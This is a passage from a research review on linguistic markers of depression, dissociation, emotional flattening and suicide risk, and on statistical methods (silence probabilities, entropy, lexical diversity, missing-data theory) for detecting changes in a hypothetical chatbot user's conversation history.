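Reviews, including that of Smrke and colleagues, report that depressed people use fewer positive-emotion words, which is the best-known loss in their language. In the forums that Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone studied, people in recovery used more of these words than any other group, so this marker may track a person's state better than absolutist words do. However, the type of forum could also explain the difference, because people go to recovery forums to post good news.

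The results from new mothers are less encouraging. On Twitter, Witkowska and colleagues found no relationship between positive words and the psychologists' judgements. On Reddit, posts with more positive words were slightly more likely to describe depression when the analysis included the other markers. This may be because people also use words like "love" and "hope" when they ask for help, as in "I love my baby and I hope someone can help."

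Witkowska and colleagues also cite more basic objections to counting emotion words. In one study of Facebook users, the counts and people's reports of how they felt did not predict each other, but human readers' ratings of the same posts did predict those reports. In another study, counts from everyday speech did not predict changes in daily mood. People also manage the impression they make in public. They may feel less pressure to do so with a chatbot, though none of these studies tested this.

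Witkowska and colleagues propose measuring the language of agency, meaning words about acting, planning and controlling what happens. Depressed people often feel unable to do things, so they should use less of this language. The researchers used a language model, trained on texts that human raters had scored for agency, to rate each sentence from −100 to 100. A sentence about sinking deeper and deeper scored about −47, and one about proudly running a first kilometre after giving birth scored 56.

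Lower agency was associated with depression on both platforms. Each additional point of agency in a post reduced the odds that psychologists saw depression in it by 4% on Twitter and 7% on Reddit. Because posts differed by many points, a post one standard deviation lower in agency had nearly twice the odds of being judged to show depression on either platform. Agency also added information about depression beyond what pronouns and emotion words provided.

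Still, this compares posts with other posts, and both the score and the psychologists' judgement came from the same text. A woman who writes that she can't get out of bed will score low on agency and seem depressed to a psychologist for much the same reason. It would be more informative to know whether women whose agency scores fell over several weeks went on to become depressed, by some measure other than their posts.

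A low agency score also doesn't necessarily mean that something has disappeared from a person's writing. Nora's average would fall if she stopped writing sentences like "I'm going to book the rehearsal room", but it would also fall if she kept writing about her plans and added sentences about feeling helpless.

| Marker in depression | Addition or loss | Could it show absence? |
|---|---|---|
| More "I", "me", "my" | Addition | No |
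| More absolutist words | Addition | No |
| More words about death and negative emotion | Addition | No |
| Fewer positive-emotion words | Loss | Partly: pleasure may be missing, but the count does not show which pleasures |
| Less language of agency | Either | Partly, if plans and decisions have dropped out |
| Less writing and simpler sentences | Loss | Partly, but it also happens when people are busy |

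The evidence for the bottom row is mixed. *Multimodal observable cues* reports that depressed people tend to write less on social media, but it also cites a study that linked depression to more characters in text messages.

Even a real drop in positive words is different from the disappearance of Ines. A dictionary groups hundreds of words together, so Nora's score could stay level if she stopped mentioning one friend and started writing about a new series of novels. Depressed people also don't always talk less about others. In *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression*, Min, Yeum and colleagues (2025) recorded psychiatric interviews with 92 Korean patients over a year and found that those with more severe depression used more words about family. The patients were answering an interviewer's questions, and may have come partly to discuss family trouble. But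 a program that treated fewer mentions of relatives as a sign of depression would have misjudged them.

### Dissociation

In dissociation, parts of a person's mental life that normally fit together, including memory, identity, emotion and the sense of their own body, become disconnected. Some people feel detached from their body, which clinicians call depersonalisation, or from the world around them, which they call derealisation. Others can't recall parts of their past. It seems plausible that such a person would leave themselves out of their account of an event, writing "there was shouting and somebody left" where they once would have written "I shouted at him and left". The absence would then be within a text that still describes the event.

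*Episodic Autobiographical Memory Impairment and Differences in Pronoun Use* (Becquet, Cogez and colleagues, 2021) examines pronoun use in functional amnesia, a loss of personal memories that brain damage can't explain. The researchers asked five French-speaking patients and eight healthy people to recount events from different periods of their lives. They classified the subject of each clause as first person ("I") or general ("it", "somebody"). The subject was general in 41% of the patients' clauses and 25% of the healthy group's.

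The patients used general subjects such as "somebody" more than the healthy group did, but they did not use "I" significantly less. Their pronoun use also did not correlate with their scores on a dissociation questionnaire. Two of the five patients used general subjects more than "I", and both had lost part or all of their sense of who they were. People who can't remember an event may also describe it in general terms simply because they have no details to give.

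Becquet and colleagues also included a comparison group of five people with transient global amnesia, a sudden loss of memory that clears within a day. These patients used "I" more than their healthy counterparts. Within the group, those with higher depersonalisation scores used "I" more, the opposite of what the theory predicts. With only five people, a result in either direction could easily be chance.

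The psychologist Wilma Bucci has a broader theory of how people put experience into words, called the referential process. *An Overview of Referential Process Linguistic Measures in the Italian Language* (Mariani, Di Trani and colleagues, 2025) describes its three phases. The person first feels something in the body, often while speaking hesitantly. They then put the feeling into words through an image or a specific episode, and finally reflect on what it meant. Trauma or inner conflict can break the connection between feeling and words, which Bucci regards as dissociation. The feeling then stays in the body, or the person explains what happened in abstract language that has little to do with how it felt.

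The theory suggests that Nora's messages could lose detail even if she keeps writing about the same subjects. In spring she might describe how the drummer dropped a stick in the second song and everyone laughed. Later she might write that rehearsals can be a source of stress. A count of subjects would still include music, so it would not show that the scene, the people and the feeling were missing.

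The evidence for the theory is indirect. Mariani and colleagues review 22 Italian studies that measured these phases with computerised dictionaries. In one, women undergoing fertility treatment wrote about it less vividly if they had difficulty identifying their feelings. In another, people who rationalised more when writing about the COVID-19 lockdown reported more distress. None of the studies was designed to compare dissociating people with others, several followed a single patient in therapy, and all came from the three research groups that developed the Italian measures. People also normally use abstract language when they ask a chatbot for general advice, so a drop in vividness may reflect the request rather than the person's state.

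The largest relevant study concerns trauma, not dissociation itself. In *Early Linguistic Markers of Trauma-Specific Processing Predict Post-trauma Adjustment*, Kleim, Horn and colleagues (2018) asked 163 assault survivors to describe the assault, on average 18 days afterwards. Each survivor also described a bad but non-traumatic event from around the same time. Six months later, interviewers assessed their symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

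People whose account of the assault contained fewer cognitive-processing words, such as "cause" and "know", had more symptoms later (a modest standardised effect of −0.19). The idea is that people use these words when working out what happened and why, and that those who do less of this recover less well. More words about death (0.14) and more uses of "I" (0.17) also predicted worse symptoms. Together, the word counts from the assault accounts explained a further 7% of the variation in later symptoms after accounting for early symptoms, verbal intelligence and the account of the other event.

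Using fewer cognitive-processing words predicted worse symptoms later, a rare case of the scarcity of a type of word predicting an outcome. But the effect appeared only after statistical adjustment. The unadjusted correlation was −0.14 and not significant. When Kleim and colleagues compared the word counts with questionnaires, "I" remained a useful predictor, but cognitive-processing words did not.

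The people who fared worse also used more "I", so a fall in "I" can't serve as a general sign of trauma. Dissociating people could still use "I" less, because PTSD and dissociation overlap but are not the same thing. However, detecting dissociation from pronouns would mean relying on evidence from five patients with a rare form of amnesia.

### Flattening

Psychiatrists have long described patients who say little, in a flat voice, with few signs of feeling. They call the reduced speech "poverty of speech" and classify it as a disturbance of thought and language. It is best known in schizophrenia but also occurs in depression.

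Transcripts show less of this change than clinical descriptions suggest. *Linking spontaneous speech, cognition, and psychopathology across affective and psychotic disorders* (Mülfarth, Seuffert and colleagues, 2026) recorded 372 German speakers telling stories about pictures for about 12 minutes each. Of the speakers, 119 had major depression, 27 had bipolar disorder, 48 had schizophrenia-spectrum disorders and 178 were healthy. The researchers measured 28 features of their language, including vocabulary variety, sentence complexity and coherence. Most of these features did not differ between groups. The clearest differences were between healthy people and those with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders, who used the simplest sentences.

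Some of the patients were in remission, which would have diluted any effect. The task may also have hidden it, because a person who has stopped volunteering anything may still tell a story when a researcher hands them a picture and encourages them to go on. Poverty of speech could, though this is a guess, show more clearly in a chatbot history, because users choose what to write and when to stop.

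Depression may also flatten positive emotion more than negative emotion. Smrke and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 19 studies in which depressed people reacted less than others to positive things but no differently to negative ones. If this carries over to writing, Nora's delight in the band would fade before her irritation with her boss, and a measure of overall emotional intensity might barely change.

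It is also unclear whether emotional variety should increase or decrease over time. Witkowska and colleagues cite research in which people with more severe depression varied more in their use of negative words on Facebook but less on Twitter, and only the Twitter result looks like flattening.

The voice provides better evidence. Reviews agree fairly well that depressed people speak more slowly, pause longer and vary their pitch less. Min, Yeum and colleagues ran one of the few within-person tests of flattening, examining whether such changes reveal a relapse. They compared 212 pairs of recordings from consecutive clinic visits. In 24 pairs, the patient had gone from no depression or mild depression to moderate or severe depression.

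They measured performance with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a program scores a randomly chosen relapse higher than a randomly chosen pair without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| What the program used | AUC for detecting relapse |
|---|---|
| Age and sex | 0.55 |
| Sound of the voice | 0.695 |
| Words | 0.344 |
| Voice and words together | 0.70 |

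The best program relied mostly on reduced vocal energy, flatter intonation and slower articulation. At its chosen threshold, it would have caught about 12 of the 24 relapses and raised about 29 false alarms. When the researchers added patients with ordinary major depression to the sample, the AUC fell to 0.505, roughly chance level.

Predictions from words alone had an AUC below 0.5, meaning they ranked relapses below non-relapses more often than not. Min, Yeum and colleagues think their definition of relapse was partly responsible, because language changed most in patients who were already severely depressed, and further worsening in those patients did not count as relapse. When they redefined relapse as a 50% rise in symptoms, the AUC for words rose to 0.631. Their explanation is reasonable, but they found it after seeing the poor result, so it needs a fresh test.

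This is discouraging for typed conversations, because the flattening that best revealed relapse was in the sound of the voice. The system would receive none of that flattening if Nora typed, or if it kept only transcripts of her speech.

There is some evidence that people's writing flattens before a crisis. *Early Detection of Mental Health Crises through Artifical-Intelligence-Powered Social Media Analysis* (2024) reports that people's vocabulary became less varied before a crisis, as measured by the number of different words divided by the total. They also replied to others less, often before a depressive episode. But both large increases and large decreases in posting preceded crises, so a program that checked only for decreases would have missed people who began posting far more than usual.

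### The two weeks before an attempt

A marker that distinguishes depressed people from others is of limited use for detecting a suicidal crisis, because most depressed people are not about to attempt suicide. Suicidal thoughts can also rise and fall within a day. *In their own words* (2026), a set of case studies of adolescents' smartphone language before they went into hospital, argues that researchers should ask when a person is at risk as well as who is.

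The study with data most like a long chatbot history is *Can Text Messages Identify Suicide Risk in Real Time?*, which collected 189,478 text messages from 33 people who had attempted suicide. Participants identified the dates of their attempts and periods of lower risk, such as times when they had suicidal thoughts but made no attempt. The researchers used language analysis software to score the messages for self-focus, positive and negative feeling, and social engagement. They compared each person's messages from the two weeks before an attempt with those from the same person's lower-risk periods.

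They asked whether average levels differed and, separately, whether levels rose or fell more steeply. Invented numbers for positive-emotion words illustrate the difference.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an attempt | 4% | 2% | 3% | −2 points |
| Lower-risk period | 3% | 3% | 3% | None |

An average over the fortnight would make these two periods look identical.

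In the real data, no feature's average level uniquely distinguished the period before an attempt. Changes over time distinguished it better. As an attempt approached, anger increased and positive emotion decreased more than in the comparison periods.

The decline in positive emotion is the strongest support so far for a within-person loss before a crisis. The rise in anger fits the hostility that adults in Bagge and colleagues' study reported in the final hours before a suicide attempt, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people go quiet. Both distinctive slopes were in measures of emotion rather than in social engagement, the closest of the three measures to withdrawal.

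This pilot study is too limited to build on yet. It had only 33 participants, all of whom had survived, and the researchers tested several features, so some may have stood out by chance. Participants dated their own past crises. The researchers also knew when each attempt occurred before they measured the slope leading up to it. A live system would have to assess a two-week decline in cheerfulness before anyone knew whether an attempt would follow.

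### Before and after a diagnosis

In *Linguistic trajectories of bipolar disorder on social media*, Plank and Zlomuzica (2025) followed language over years instead of weeks. They used people's own statements on social media to date each bipolar disorder diagnosis, then compared these people's posts over time with those of people who reported depression or no mental health condition.

People's language changed in many ways around the time of their diagnosis. Their posts reflected disturbed mood, as well as substance abuse, time in hospital, physical illness, trouble with other people and unusual thoughts. Their writing also changed in coherence. This shows that a major change in someone's life can be visible in their ordinary posts, without anyone asking them questions.

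Most of these changes concern things people began to write about, so they are not evidence of absence. Some may also result from the diagnosis itself, since a person who has just left hospital with a new prescription has new things to discuss. The illness may also have begun years before it was diagnosed.

After the diagnosis, people's discussion of mood symptoms rose and fell in a cycle of about 12 months, which Plank and Zlomuzica link to seasonal changes in mood. This complicates the choice of baseline. If Nora's early period were in June and her later one in November, some of the difference might be seasonal. The fairest comparison would be with the previous November, but few histories go back that far.

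### Other languages and other platforms

Use of "I" is the best-replicated marker of depression in English, but Min, Yeum and colleagues found no significant relationship in Korean between first-person singular pronouns and the severity of depression. One reason may be that all their patients had bipolar disorder. Another may be that Korean speakers often omit a pronoun when the subject is clear. The researchers also machine-translated the transcripts into English before counting, so the software had to supply many of the missing pronouns, and the count may partly reflect how it did so.

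French poses a different problem because the pronoun "on" can mean either the general "one" or "we", and Becquet and colleagues had to decide which their participants meant. A chatbot company that applied an English word list to users around the world would have similar problems in every language, and a multilingual user could appear to change mood when they had only switched languages.

Even within English, the use of "I" varies by platform. In the posts that Witkowska and colleagues collected, "I" words made up 4.7% of the average tweet and 8.5% of the average Reddit post. That gap is larger than the differences these studies attribute to depression. People who used more "I" words also used more negative words on Reddit, but the two were almost unrelated on Twitter. The researchers suggest that people use Reddit to confide in others and Twitter to broadcast.

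*Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (2026) studies what teenagers type on their phones, which can include messages, posts and searches. This gives a broader view of a person than data from any one platform, but it also intrudes on their privacy.

People use a chatbot in more ways than they use Twitter or Reddit. Nora might confide in it at midnight and have it write a cover letter the next morning. If she pastes in a draft of the letter, it will be full of "I", confidence and plans, and her word counts will look like a sudden recovery. If she types "awake again, tired", the message will contain no "I". Frequent use of "I" is the marker of depression that psychologists have replicated most often, but hers would fall as her messages grew flatter, when depression should make it rise.

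## How can a disappearance or a narrowing be measured in text?

Word counts measure only what a person has written, so measuring a silence also requires an estimate of how often the subject would have come up if nothing had changed. Ecologists have long made such estimates for animals that nobody has seen lately, and linguists for words that do not appear in a sample of text. They did not design their methods for chatbot histories, and Nora's 55 sessions show several ways those methods can mislead.

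### The chance of a silence

Suppose a subject fills a share p of a person's sessions, and each new session is a fresh draw from the same pattern. The chance that one session is about something else is 1 − p, so for n sessions in a row it is:

chance of silence = (1 − p)^n

Friends were the main subject of 8 of Nora's 40 early sessions, so p is 20%, and the chance of fifteen sessions without them as the main subject is 0.8^15, or about 3.5%. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) gives the complementary formula, for the chance that something appears at least once in a sample.

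| What goes missing | Share of early sessions | Chance of 15 sessions without it | Sessions of silence before the chance drops below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends or family | 35% | 0.16% | 7 |
| Friends | 20% | 3.5% | 14 |
| Family | 15% | 8.7% | 19 |
| A subject that came up twice | 5% | 46% | 59 |

Researchers conventionally treat a result as significant below 5%. At that threshold, and at the pace of the volunteers in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, the test would take seven sessions, or about 11 days, to detect the loss of someone Nora wrote about often. It would take 59 sessions, or three months, for someone who came up once a month.

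Merging friends and family into one category turns a mildly surprising silence into a very surprising one, even though the sessions are the same. Merging them or keeping them separate is reasonable, but the analyst has to decide before looking at the later period. An analyst who merges them after seeing that both rows are empty has chosen the category because it was empty, so 0.16% greatly overstates how surprising the silence is.

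The 20% is only an estimate from 40 sessions. Nora's long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10.5% to 35%. The chance of silence would be 19% at the low end of that range and 0.16% at the high end.

*Missing and presumed lost* (Smith and Solow, 2011) describes a test for extinction that does not require a known sighting rate. If n sightings fall at random over a period of length T, the chance that all of them fall before some date t is (t/T)^n. People reported the Caribbean monk seal in 1915, 1922, 1932, 1948 and 1952, and never again. Counting from the first sighting to 2011, the chance that the other four would all fall by 1952 is (37/96)^4, or 2.2%. If Nora's last session about friends was her 40th of 55, the same test gives (40/55)^8, or 7.8%. Allowing for uncertainty about the baseline more than doubles the original figure and takes it above the usual threshold.

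The seal result assumes that sightings came at a steady rate until they stopped. When Smith and Solow allowed for a rate that was already falling, the figure rose from 2.2% to 17%, though they saw no sign of such a decline in the record. The same adjustment could be misleading for Nora. If she wrote about her friends less and less through the spring, it would make a final silence less surprising, even though the gradual decline might be what would worry a friend.

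### Subjects compete for sessions

Nora's table records only the main subject of each session, so when one subject takes up more sessions, fewer are left for the others. Twelve of her fifteen later sessions are about sleep, which leaves three. In the early period, 8 of the 36 sessions that were not about sleep were about friends. At that rate, the chance that none of the three later sessions would be about friends is (28/36)^3, or 47%. Given how much she now writes about sleep, the absence of friends as a main subject is not surprising.

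The growth in sleep, by contrast, is very unlikely to be chance. If sleep still had its old share of 10%, the probability of it coming up in twelve or more of fifteen sessions would be about one in three billion. This increase is the strongest statistical signal in Nora's table, and it accounts for most of the apparent evidence of absence.

Counting mentions instead of main subjects reduces this problem. *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers* (Chao, Gotelli and colleagues, 2014) sets out a suitable model for ecologists who use traps or nets. The ecologists record only whether each species is present in each trap, and one trap can hold many species. Similarly, one session can mention Ines, the boss and a sister. Suppose Nora named Ines in 12 of her 40 early sessions, whatever their main subject. The chance of fifteen sessions without her name would then be 0.7^15, or about 0.5%.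 Some crowding out may remain, since a short complaint at four in the morning leaves little room to mention anyone else.

### Looking for many silences at once

A program that monitors a history has to track many subjects, because its designers can't know in advance that friends are the subject to watch. Suppose it tracks mentions of 20 subjects, each with an independent 3.5% chance of vanishing by luck. The chance that at least one vanishes is 1 − 0.965^20, or about 51%. An alarm triggered by any missing subject would therefore go off for about half of all users whose habits had not changed.

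This is the multiple-comparison problem, and it appears even with Nora's five main subjects. In fifteen random draws from her early pattern, there is about a 32% chance that at least one of the five never appears, mainly because family and sleep were already fairly rare.

Automatic sorting can produce far more categories. Plank and Zlomuzica ran a topic model, a program that groups texts by subject, on 202,044 posts by people with bipolar disorder and got 244 interpretable topics. If each topic had a 5% chance of vanishing from one person's history by luck, about 12 would vanish.

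The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 subjects, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.25%. The absence of friends, at 3.5%, would no longer count, but the absence of friends and family together would if somebody had chosen that category beforehand. But the correction also makes real losses harder to detect. With 244 topics, one that used to come up in a fifth of Nora's sessions would have to be missing for 39 sessions, or about two months, before the program could flag it.

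Another approach estimates how many of the missing items have really disappeared. Smith and Solow compared two surveys of the seabed near a sewage outfall off Boston. Of the 203 species found in 1996, 49 (about 24%) were missing from the 2007 sample. Most of the 49 had been rare in 1996, so the second sample could easily have missed them. Allowing for this, Smith and Solow estimated that only about 6% of the original species, or roughly 12, had disappeared. A similar method could support a claim that some subjects had really disappeared from a conversation history with many subjects, but it wouldn't identify which ones.

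### The effective number of subjects

Contraction concerns the whole range of subjects, so a single number for the range avoids testing each subject separately. The usual choice is Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain we would be about the subject of a randomly chosen session:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is each subject's share of sessions, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ is the sum over all subjects. If every session has the same subject, H is zero. Nora's entropy falls from 1.54 to 0.63.

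Those figures are hard to interpret, and *Entropy and diversity* (Jost, 2006) argues that it is a mistake to treat entropy as diversity itself. A community of 16 equally common species is twice as diverse as one of eight, but its base-two entropy is only 4, compared with 3. Jost's solution is to take exp(H), the effective number of species, which is the number of equally common species that would produce the same entropy. Nora's effective number of subjects falls from 4.7 to 1.9. If *Bowling with ChatGPT* used natural logarithms, its rise in entropy from 1.0 to 1.7 means that the effective number of subjects doubled, from 2.7 to 5.5.

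Chao and colleagues recommend reporting at least three effective numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare categories.

| Measure | What it emphasises | Nora's early period | Nora's later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of subjects | Rare and common subjects equally | 5 | 3 |
| exp(H) | Each subject in proportion to its share | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| 1 ÷ Σp² | The most common subjects | 4.4 | 1.5 |

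All three fall, but the simple count falls least, because one session about music is enough to keep music on the list.

The two periods also differ in length, and a longer record turns up more subjects. A user who never discussed the same thing twice would cover 40 subjects in 40 sessions and 15 in 15, which would look like a contraction of more than half even though their curiosity had not changed. Chao and colleagues therefore reduce the larger sample to the size of the smaller one, a procedure called rarefaction. Here, that means averaging over every possible way of drawing 15 of the 40 early sessions. Nora's early figure then drops from 4.7 to 4.3, still far above the later 1.9.

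A formula can also correct for the bias. Entropy estimated from a small sample is too low on average, by roughly (K − 1)/2N, where K is the number of possible subjects and N is the number of sessions. Adding this amount to Nora's entropy gives her 4.9 effective subjects early and 2.1 later.

The bias makes little difference to Nora's result, but it can matter a great deal in other studies. Arora and colleagues repeated a study of whether a noun's grammatical gender is linked to the adjectives people use with it. With a better entropy estimator, the measured link was weaker in all seven languages tested, falling in Italian from 20% to 11% of the possible maximum. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) notes that the simple estimate tends to be too low in small samples, which may have fewer observations than categories. Fifteen sessions sorted into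 244 topics would be an extreme case.

For Nora, the choice of labels matters much more. Suppose a more careful reader divided her twelve later sessions on sleep into four on noise, four on medication and four on bad dreams, and her four early ones into two on noise, one on medication and one on bad dreams. Her effective number of subjects would fall from 5.2 to 4.5, and most of the contraction would disappear. Neither set of labels is wrong. Ecologists have a version of the effective number that treats similar species as partly the same, but to use it here, someone would have to decide how similar bad dreams are to medication.

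A narrow range isn't always associated with doing badly, either. *Bursts of Activity* (2020) studied Talklife, an online peer-support network, and looked for a particular kind of beneficial change in its users. Users who experienced this change had posted in more categories on average than those who didn't (6.7 against 4.3), though this might only be because they posted more. But people whose posts and replies were mostly in the same category were also more likely than others to experience the change during a burst of activity (37% against 17%). The researchers treat this focus as a sign that a user is looking for a smaller community within the site.

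### Measuring flattening

The simplest measure of vocabulary variety is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Nora's message "Awake again, tired" scores 1 because all three words are different. A 100-word paragraph she wrote in the spring might score 0.7 because it repeats words like "the" and "and". The ratio tends to rise as messages get shorter, so it can make Nora's vocabulary look more varied when she is only writing less.

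The ratio falls as a text gets longer because people reuse common words. *Early Detection of Mental Health Crises through Artifical-Intelligence-Powered Social Media Analysis* used the same ratio and found that vocabulary became less varied before a crisis, but longer posts could have produced that result.

Bestgen (2024) concludes in *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts* that all texts should be reduced to the same length before comparing them. The main measures do this in different ways.

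| Measure | Method | Usual setting |
|---|---|---|
| MATTR (moving-average type-token ratio) | Averages the ratio over a window that moves along the text one word at a time | 50 words |
| MTLD (measure of textual lexical diversity) | Finds the average length of the stretches over which the ratio stays above a set level | A ratio of 0.72 |
| HD-D (hypergeometric distribution D) | Calculates the ratio expected in a random sample of the text's words | 42 words |

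Bestgen tested measures of vocabulary diversity on essays by people learning English. Length had almost no effect on HD-D and little on MATTR or MTLD. An earlier validation study, *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D*, had found that only MTLD was unaffected by length. Bestgen attributes such contradictions partly to a common test that cuts a text into pieces. Cutting removes repetitions between distant parts of the text, which HD-D is supposed to count, so the test is biased against it.

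The results also depend on the settings, which is a less familiar problem. Some essays were more varied than others at one window size but less varied at another. A claim that Nora's vocabulary has shrunk would therefore be more convincing if it held at several settings.

Her messages are also very short. If she sends six three-word messages a session, that is 18 words, so a 50-word window takes three sessions to fill. One could join all her messages about sleep in date order and move the window along them. In *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, Bestgen recommends the measure for following variety through a long text, as here, but not for giving a text a single score. Words near either end fall into fewer windows and so count for less. In an artificial 200-word text, moving 48 unique words from one end to the middle raised the score from 0.18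 to 0.34.

None of these measures takes account of meaning. "Up again", "still not asleep" and "another bad night" have no words in common but amount to the same complaint. Sentence embeddings can detect this kind of repetition. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model produces for a sentence, which places it in a space where sentences with similar meanings are close together. The average distance between pairs of Nora's messages would show how spread out they are:

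spread = average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs of messages

Measuring the spread of message embeddings requires no subject labels, so nobody has to decide whether bad dreams are a separate subject. But the spread also shrinks when someone covers fewer subjects, so a test for flattening should again compare only messages about sleep. Both periods need the same embedding model, because distances from different models are not comparable.

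For emotion, the obvious measure is variance, the average squared distance of each score from the person's mean. Suppose a program scores messages from −5 (very unhappy) to 5 (very happy), and that five early messages score 3, −2, 4, −3 and 3, while five later ones score −1, −1, 0, −1 and −2. The mean falls from 1 to −1, and the variance falls from 8.4 to 0.4. The mean alone would show the lower mood but not the loss of highs and lows.

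*Emotion Dynamics in Movie Dialogues* (Hipson and Mohammad, 2021) presents a fuller set of measures. It scores the emotional associations of each word a film character speaks, then calculates the character's typical state, how much it varies, and how quickly it changes and recovers. The method needs no training data, so it would be easy to apply to a chatbot history. But scores from very short texts are unstable, and as Nora's messages got shorter, this noise could increase the variance and hide the flattening.

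Variety can also mean distinguishing one bad feeling from another. *Emotion Granularity from Text* (2024) measures how much pairs of emotions occur together in a person's writing. If Nora's sadness, anger and fear once appeared on different days and now always appear together, she is expressing less variety, even if the strength of each emotion still changes. The study proposes this measure as an indicator for groups of people, which is a less demanding use than detecting a change in one person.

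*Language Markers of Emotion Flexibility Predict Depression and Anxiety Treatment Outcomes* (2026) is closer to practice, because it used changes in emotion from one utterance to the next to identify patients who were not responding to treatment. It reports that the proportion of patients classified as non-responders matched earlier estimates from questionnaires. This match is weak support on its own, since a program could find the right number of non-responders while choosing the wrong patients.

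### Missing data and complete silence

In statistics, a missing value is one that exists but nobody recorded. Nora either saw Ines last week or didn't, but her conversation history doesn't show which. Treating the gap as a "no" fills in the value with an assumption.

In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when researchers can safely ignore the process that makes data go missing. Statisticians now distinguish three types of missing data, which *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment* illustrates with studies that send people short surveys on their phones.

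| Case | Example from phone surveys | Possible example for Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random: unrelated to anything measured | A technical fault loses some answers | A fault deletes a week of sessions |
| Missing at random: explained by things the researchers did record | People skip questions about exercise at work, and their location is on record | She leaves out friends when she has a deadline, and her messages mention the deadline |
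| Missing not at random: depends on the missing value itself | People skip questions about exercise because they are exercising | She leaves out friends because she has stopped seeing them |

The last case is also called informative missingness, because whether an entry is missing is related to what it would have contained. Suppose Nora has ten good days, which she would rate 7 out of 10, and ten bad days, which she would rate 3. Her true average is 5. If she writes on eight of the good days and two of the bad ones, the average in her history is 6.2. If she then stops writing on bad days, that average rises to 7 even though nothing in her life has improved.

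Filling the gaps with Nora's recorded average would repeat the error. So would assuming that her last known state continued, which researchers call carrying the last observation forward. The National Academies' *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) warns that people who use such methods are often unaware of the assumptions behind them, and that data can't confirm those assumptions. A chatbot's stored note that Nora plays bass also carries an old observation forward.

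But gaps aren't always signs of a bad state. *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation* surveyed German psychotherapy outpatients by phone for a week. The patients answered 85% of the prompts on average, and neither earlier suicidal thoughts nor earlier feelings of entrapment predicted which prompts they missed. *A Change Would Do You Good…or Would It?* studied emotion and depression in adolescent girls and found that girls with a lower usual level of negative emotion were more likely to miss a later depression assessment.

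The outpatient result is reassuring but inconclusive. It relates missed prompts to how people felt earlier, and how they felt when they missed a prompt is unknown. The sample also included only people who answered at least half of the prompts. A chatbot user like Nora receives no prompts, so there is no record of the messages she didn't send.

This matters most when a person stops writing completely. With no sessions, n is zero in the formula for a missing subject, and (1 − p)^0 is 1, so silence about friends is certain and is not evidence of anything. Smith and Solow make the equivalent point about wildlife, where the rate of sightings depends on how much people look as well as on how many animals there are. Unlike the fifteen sessions without Ines, which are like voyages that found no seals, a month without sessions is like a month when no boat went out.

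Detecting complete silence requires a test based on time. The volunteers in *Bowling with ChatGPT* averaged about 0.65 conversations a day. If conversations came at random at that rate, about 1% of weeks would have none. But people use chatbots in bursts, go on holiday and switch to competitors, so gaps that long are probably much more common.

Comparison also becomes unreliable below a minimum amount of data. *Challenges in Using mHealth Data From Smartphones and Wearable Devices* found that most of its measures needed eight days of data in each 14-day window. Nora has about nine sessions in a fortnight, some probably on the same day, so she might not reach eight days. Those measures came from devices that record continuously, so a few short conversations may need a longer window.

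### What a small probability leaves open

The calculations for Nora's missing subjects assume that each session is independent of the last, but in real conversations subjects come in runs. If Nora tends to spend three sessions in a row on whatever is on her mind, her fifteen later sessions contain only about five independent choices of subject. The chance that friends come up in none of the five is 0.8^5, or 33%, compared with 3.5% if all fifteen sessions were independent.

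With a long history, one can avoid this assumption by checking how often a subject went missing for fifteen sessions in the past and then came back. The average volunteer's 461 conversations contain 30 separate blocks of fifteen, which is enough for a rough answer, but Nora's early period contains only two.

The boundary between her two periods is another problem. If someone placed it after session 40 because mentions of her friends stop there, they in effect tried many possible dates and kept the one that gave the most striking difference. Change-point detection programs, which search for the date of a change, have to allow for this.

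The 3.5% is the chance that somebody with Nora's old habits would go fifteen sessions without one about friends. It is not the chance that her habits are unchanged, and it doesn't mean that she has a 96.5% chance of being in trouble. A smaller figure would make luck a poorer explanation, but it would not favour loneliness over night shifts or any other harmless explanation. Similarly, Smith and Solow's test indicated that some species had really gone from the seabed near Boston, but they saw no reason to blame the sewage outfall. The later survey had also found 36 species that were absent from the earlier one, and nobody knew how many would normally come and go in eleven years.

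## How well do programs find change in one person's writing over time?

Researchers have tested programs that look for change in real people's writing, but nearly always for changes in mood, not for subjects the person has stopped mentioning. Until recently, most work in this area didn't look for change. Tsakalidis, Chim and colleagues (2022) explain in *Overview of the CLPsych 2022 Shared Task* that most earlier research classified people, for example by suicide risk or by whether they had a particular condition. Other programs labelled single posts. A program that read all 55 of Nora's sessions and labelled her "depressed" might be right but wouldn't show that anything had changed in the last three weeks, and one that labelled each message separately would have no baseline to compare it with.

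### Moments of change

Tsakalidis, Nanni and colleagues (2022) proposed a different task in *Identifying Moments of Change from Longitudinal User Text*. A program follows one person's posts in order and looks for moments of change, where mood either shifts suddenly between positive and negative (a switch) or begins to build gradually in one direction (an escalation). An example of a switch is somebody complaining of another useless day and then announcing that they got the job. Sadness that deepens over several posts is an escalation.

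The researchers took 500 timelines, containing 18,702 posts, from the peer-support network TalkLife. Each covers about two weeks of a different user's posts. Three annotators with humanities degrees read every timeline, spending about five minutes on each. They marked the first post of a switch or the most intense post of an escalation, then every other post that was part of that switch or escalation. A label counted if at least two annotators chose it.

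| Label | Posts | All three annotators agreed | At least two agreed | Best system's precision | Best system's recall | Best system's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 885 | 8% | 30% | 40% | 26% | 0.32 |
| Escalation | 2,018 | 19% | 50% | 57% | 46% | 0.51 |
| Neither | 15,799 | 69% | 89% | 90% | 94% | 0.92 |

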